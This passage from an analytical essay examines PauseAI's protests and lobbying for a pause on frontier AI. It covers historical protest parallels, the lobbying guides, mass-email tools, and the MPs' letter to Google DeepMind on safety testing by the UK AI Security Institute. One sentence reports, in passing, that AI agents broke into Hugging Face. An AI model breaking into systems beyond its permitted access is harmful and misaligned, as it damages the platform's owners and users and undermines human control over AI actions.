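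Other cases offer better evidence that protest can stop a technology. In 1989 a movement in Soviet Kazakhstan, led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for that year. The test site closed in 1991. In 2021 Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, objected to a Harvard experiment related to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The university's advisory committee put the test flight on hold about a month later. European protesters also helped halt new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and protesters in Germany helped end nuclear power there.

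These campaigns overcame military and commercial interests, which shows that a valuable technology can be restrained. But they had advantages that PauseAI lacks. A university is easier to embarrass than a company that has invested billions. German campaigners won their final phase-out after the Fukushima disaster showed voters what could go wrong. And each government could act alone, whereas PauseAI needs rival powers to stop together. The campaigns also don't settle whether protesters should stay within the law, since activists in Britain and France tore up trial crops during the campaign against genetic modification.

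The closest parallel is probably the American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. Its supporters wanted both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons but could put pressure on only one of them. Ronald Reagan nevertheless moved towards arms control, and treaties with the Soviet Union followed. How much credit the campaign deserves is debatable, since Soviet politics changed too. Still, the campaign suggests that a movement may not need a branch in China if it can push the US government to negotiate. The freeze campaign also had the great advantage that everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

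### Were the protests premature?

Some critics say PauseAI has copied the form of the climate movement but lacks the conditions that made that movement work. They argue that a small crowd warning of extinction by machines that don't yet exist may look foolish without the scientific consensus that climate protesters had behind them. They also expect PauseAI's allies to pull it towards unrelated goals, such as restricting image generators.

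The February march gave them some support. Transformer found illustrators angry about companies using their work and many people worried about data centres and water, though PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk. A coalition like that can draw a large crowd, but its members may not all accept the same law. The complaint about consensus has weakened somewhat. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, and in 2026 several AI company leaders called for slower development. Experts still disagree about how likely catastrophe is.

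*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, makes a more precise version of the objection. It argues that protests can grow because a few people will come alone, others will join once those few have appeared, and each crowd can make a bigger one possible. But this can't happen if most of the public has no opinion on AI risk yet. People who first hear about it from a handful of odd-looking protesters may also dismiss it and be harder to persuade afterwards.

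A PauseAI organiser replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones. Other commenters pointed to Hong Kong in 2019 and the George Floyd protests in 2020, which grew very quickly after a triggering event. One had taken part in large German protests against a railway station, Stuttgart 21, and did not remember a long series of small ones beforehand. Another answered that southern Germany already had decades of environmental protest to build on. The sceptic suggested that a movement which fails to grow for many months is unlikely to start growing. This prediction has not held up well in London, where PauseAI's turnout was flat or falling for more than a year before it rose in 2025 and 2026.

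The 2023 forum post advertised a protest but left open whether protests would turn AI safety into a partisan issue or use up goodwill that others needed to influence companies and governments from the inside. It also raised the possibility that protests would make regulation seem more acceptable. So far, fears about lost access look exaggerated, at least in Britain, where more than 60 politicians signed PauseAI's open letter to Google DeepMind two months after the protest at its office.

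Miller's most ambitious hope is that a million people will march in Westminster after a serious but survivable AI disaster, leading the prime minister to open talks on a pause. Even if attendance kept doubling every seven months from 1,000, it would take nearly six years to reach a million, so the scenario relies mostly on the disaster to draw the crowd. The commenter who questioned his turnout figures put the scenario's probability at about 0.5%, assuming a 50% chance that the growth would continue, a 10% chance of a suitable disaster and a 10% chance that the government would then act. Miller put the chance of a disaster at around 30% and thought a government would probably respond to one. Keeping the 50% for growth but using his 30% and an even chance of a response gives 7.5%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on guesses about events that PauseAI doesn't control.

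The break-ins of summer 2026 were a mild test of this idea. On the day PauseAI protested at Downing Street in September, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government needed to "heed the warnings" and was ready to work with other countries. But the warnings she mentioned came from people developing the technology, and she did not promise a pause.

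## Writing to lawmakers and meeting them

Protests reach politicians indirectly, through journalists and passers-by. PauseAI also wants members to approach politicians themselves, and says that "every volunteer can become an amateur lobbyist". Representatives have a duty to listen to their constituents, so a volunteer needs no AI degree or special training. Felix de Simone, who wrote PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, adds that members of Congress want to win re-election and need to know what voters think, yet few voters ever call, write or visit.

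### From the first email to the follow-up

PauseAI suggests that volunteers write to their own representative, to a politician who often takes up new digital subjects, or to the minister likely to attend the next international AI summit. The aim is to find a "champion" in each country who has enough power to push for a pause. PauseAI's *Tips for effective lobbying* advises volunteers to ask people who know the country's politics whom to approach, and to pursue anyone several of them name.

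In PauseAI's *Email Builder*, a web form, the user picks a concern and a request, such as a meeting or a debate, and gets a draft letter with gaps for the names and the country. The standard text warns of extinction and asks the recipient to work towards treaty negotiations. PauseAI recommends adding the writer's own reasons and something about the recipient's work, but warns against polishing an email for months. Volunteers can also collect signatures from professors and other prominent people. Publishing the letter adds pressure, though it may put a government on the defensive.

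De Simone's guide covers meetings in the most detail. Americans can approach the offices of their representative and two senators, and should expect to wait four to six weeks for a meeting, usually with a staff member. The volunteer first looks up the politician's committees, bills and priorities. A typical half-hour meeting has five minutes of introductions, ten on the problem and why it matters to the volunteer, five on a specific request, and ten on questions about the politician's views. The volunteer sends thanks straight afterwards, repeats the request two weeks later, and asks for another meeting after a month or more.

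PauseAI wants volunteers to send lawmakers' offices regular news about AI, so that staff come to rely on the volunteers. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* gives an American example. Its author had already met a legislator's staff when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and so could send the staff good coverage of the incident.

The two guides differ on what to ask for. In the international tips, PauseAI tells volunteers to describe AI as an existential risk and a pause as the solution. De Simone's sample request is for a bill that would require outside evaluations of powerful AI systems but leave frontier training legal. A specific bill is easier for an office to support, but volunteers who always make the easier request may never mention a pause. The marcher who complained that PauseAI's speaker in London left out existential risk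 had noticed the same omission in British campaigns to contact MPs.

### The sample campaign plan

In its guide to local organising, PauseAI gives a sample plan for an American group. The goal is to get the area's representative and both senators to publicly support a treaty that halts frontier AI development. The group tries to make AI risk visible locally and to put direct pressure on the three politicians. It sets itself these targets:

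- 10 opinion pieces and letters to the editor in local newspapers
- 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents to their congressional offices
- talks and protests that are open to the public and likely to attract journalists
- meetings with the congressional offices to present PauseAI's proposals

The organiser recruits volunteers, assigns tasks and books the meetings. One volunteer might handle the press while another runs the letters and calls. The group can hold a public letter-writing session that starts with a short talk on AI risk and the treaty. People then write their letters by hand, and the organisers supply envelopes and stamps. Seventeen people writing to all three offices would produce 51 letters, so one well-attended evening could meet that target.

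Anyone can check whether the plan meets its goal, since each politician either endorses the treaty or doesn't. PauseAI says the plan assumes that officials respond to highly visible causes with substantial public pressure. But about 17 letters per office is not much pressure when a congressional district has roughly 760,000 people. PauseAI US cites research indicating that even a handful of letters can affect a congressional office. That is believable if the effect is a meeting or a staffer's attention, but much less so if it is a senator's support for a worldwide halt.

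### Learning by doing in Australia and Britain

A co-founder of PauseAI Australia, who works in IT automation, spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician. The first meeting went badly. The staffer opened by saying that frontier AI policy was not their MP's department, and claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this hard to believe, because surveys showed that four-fifths of Australians worried about AI's negative effects, but later decided that people with such worries rarely tell their MP.

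The chapter now shares sample emails, compares the replies, and tells volunteers that contacting their MP at all matters most. An experienced volunteer can come to a beginner's first meeting, talk it over afterwards, or meet the MP in the beginner's place. In Tasmania, an MP offered a volunteer a meeting in response to a single letter, and the volunteer asked another of the chapter's founders to go instead. A fellow director, a maths teacher with no political connections, thinks this direct contact is changing politicians' minds, but far too slowly.

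PauseAI UK offers beginners similar help. In *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to Pause AI UK*, Michelle described a first meeting with an MP, Anneliese Dodds, which she attended with two other constituents from Oxford. PauseAI UK had supplied a draft email, a policy briefing and directions to the right entrance. The meeting lasted 45 minutes, though Michelle had expected ten. Dodds's worries about AI often differed from theirs, and she promised nothing. She later signed the open letter they had come to discuss, which called for a law making AI companies liable for damage their models cause. She might have signed anyway, but few of PauseAI's meetings are followed by such a clear action.

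### Do politicians lack information or incentives?

PauseAI says in its *Theory of Change* that politicians mainly lack information and emotional insight. If so, a good briefing and a personal story should help a lot. Da Rui and Fournes put more weight on incentives. They imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who believes an excellent briefing but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and none of her voters has written to her about AI.

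Their real example is the MEP Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI at its conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Elsewhere in the appeal they make the stronger claim that an MEP, presumably Bricmont, cannot act without that support. Politicians can also ask for more public support as a polite way to put campaigners off.

Fournes, who used to work in finance, adds that fund managers keep most of their clients if they lose money when everyone else does, but not if they lose it alone. A politician who warns about AI before colleagues do takes the same kind of risk, and a visible constituency reduces that risk.

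A commenter on the appeal cited the US government's ban on Anthropic's Fable model as a counterexample. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without a constituency. But he replied that a lasting international pause goes against the interests of a powerful industry and of governments seeking supremacy, and that another leader can undo an overnight decision just as quickly. His argument about incentives seems right for a pause, where the opposition is rich and organised, but less demanding measures may need only a well-informed politician.

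### Do one-minute emails carry the same weight?

If politicians' incentives are the problem, the number of people who contact them matters more than how eloquently they argue. Da Rui and Fournes rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Experienced volunteers can show worthiness in meetings, and a mass of emails shows numbers. Since the change of leadership, PauseAI has used Activoice, a tool that sends a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Each chapter chooses which politicians to target.

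But quick emails show little commitment. Da Rui and Fournes defend unpolished letters by arguing that politicians notice constituents who took the time to work out whom to write to and what to say. Activoice saves people most of that time. A staffer who recognises the template will probably conclude that a hundred such emails come from people who care only a little. A personal letter is better evidence that the sender will remember the issue at an election, and it gives the office something to answer.

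In its older advice, PauseAI tells volunteers that their emails will stand out because so few people write, which is another reason to favour personal letters. If mass emails succeeded, they would weaken that advantage. The Tasmanian letter led to a meeting, but PauseAI has not reported how many meetings its Activoice emails produced. In mid-2026 it was setting up a database to log replies, which should allow a proper comparison.

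Other campaigns also rely on sending lawmakers a large volume of messages. ControlAI, which also lobbies on extinction risk, uses a British supporter's postcode to generate a letter and posts it to the MP on paper. According to ControlAI's *Mail your MP*, more than 20,000 people have contacted their lawmakers.

### What the campaigns produced

Most of the results that PauseAI reports are outputs, meaning things its volunteers did. Outcomes, meaning things politicians then did, are much rarer.

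| Campaign | Output | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit in India | Twelve chapters generated thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries, and thousands of petition signatures | None |
| Germany | The chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the national parliament, and 152 professors signed its call for "red lines" on AI | None |
| European Parliament, February 2026 | Eight MEPs attended a conference with speakers from four political families | One MEP suggested extending EU rules |
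| British Parliament, December 2025 | PauseAI UK proposed a debate, sent all MPs a memo and drafted some of the speeches | MPs held the debate |

The MEP was Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. Da Rui and Fournes say the conference led him to suggest that the code of practice for general-purpose AI could restrict development beyond certain levels of capability. Miller remembered a narrower proposal, to cover AI that companies use internally. Neither proposal changed the code.

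The British debate took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber for MPs where they don't vote on laws. Several speakers had signed PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind that summer.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google promised to be open about how it tests its models and whether governments take part. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a six-page summary followed three weeks later, and that one expert called it "meager".

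PauseAI volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign a protest letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. *Time* and *Fortune* reported 60 signatories when it appeared on 29 August, while PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. Only 14 of the 63 were MPs, while 27 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and 22 were peers and bishops. Peers and bishops don't face election, so electoral pressure can't explain about a third of the signatures. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish a timetable for safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. They did not ask for a pause, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

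The letter's clearest result was that Google admitted it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, only after releasing the model. Google had previously avoided saying whether AISI had examined it. According to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, Google made the admission to *Time* and also insisted that it was keeping its commitments.

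On 18 November, less than three months after the letter, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced that AISI had received early access to Google's next major model. Miller, da Rui and Fournes all point out the sequence. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced Google, and Google had changed the same practice that *Time* exposed.

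But Google had other reasons to cooperate. Isaac and Larter (2025) announced a new research agreement with AISI in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, and wrote that the company had tested its most capable models with AISI since November 2023. Early access to Gemini 3 may therefore have continued an older arrangement. Google DeepMind (2025) described a wider partnership with the British government that same week. Journalists had also been criticising the missing safety report since April. The letter may have made another missing report more embarrassing, but no public evidence shows that Google would have acted differently without it.

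Google only partly met the signatories' third request. It named AISI and three private testers when it launched Gemini 3, but gave no dates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) does not name the outside groups that tested for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The British government has not supplied the missing details. In January 2026, when asked whether other companies had given AISI the same access, Narayan, a junior minister, declined to discuss individual models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

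Early access is also still voluntary, and companies can withdraw it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* covered the first time Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing, in September 2026.

### Has the lobbying changed a law or a vote?

In Britain, PauseAI's lobbying had apparently not changed the law by early December 2026. PauseAI UK had campaigned for the liability law and for an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, under which AISI would learn of attacks that use AI in new ways, but there was no sign that Parliament had adopted either. Testing before release was still voluntary that summer, and according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the government had not committed to making it compulsory. The German chapter and PauseAI Global have not reported a law or binding vote that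 their lobbying changed either.

The best candidate for a lobbying success is the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. PauseAI US volunteers had lobbied against the ban. The group counts 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails over its whole history, so its volunteers probably added some pressure. But state officials from both parties and many larger organisations also opposed the ban. The vote left states free to regulate AI but did not require anyone to slow down.
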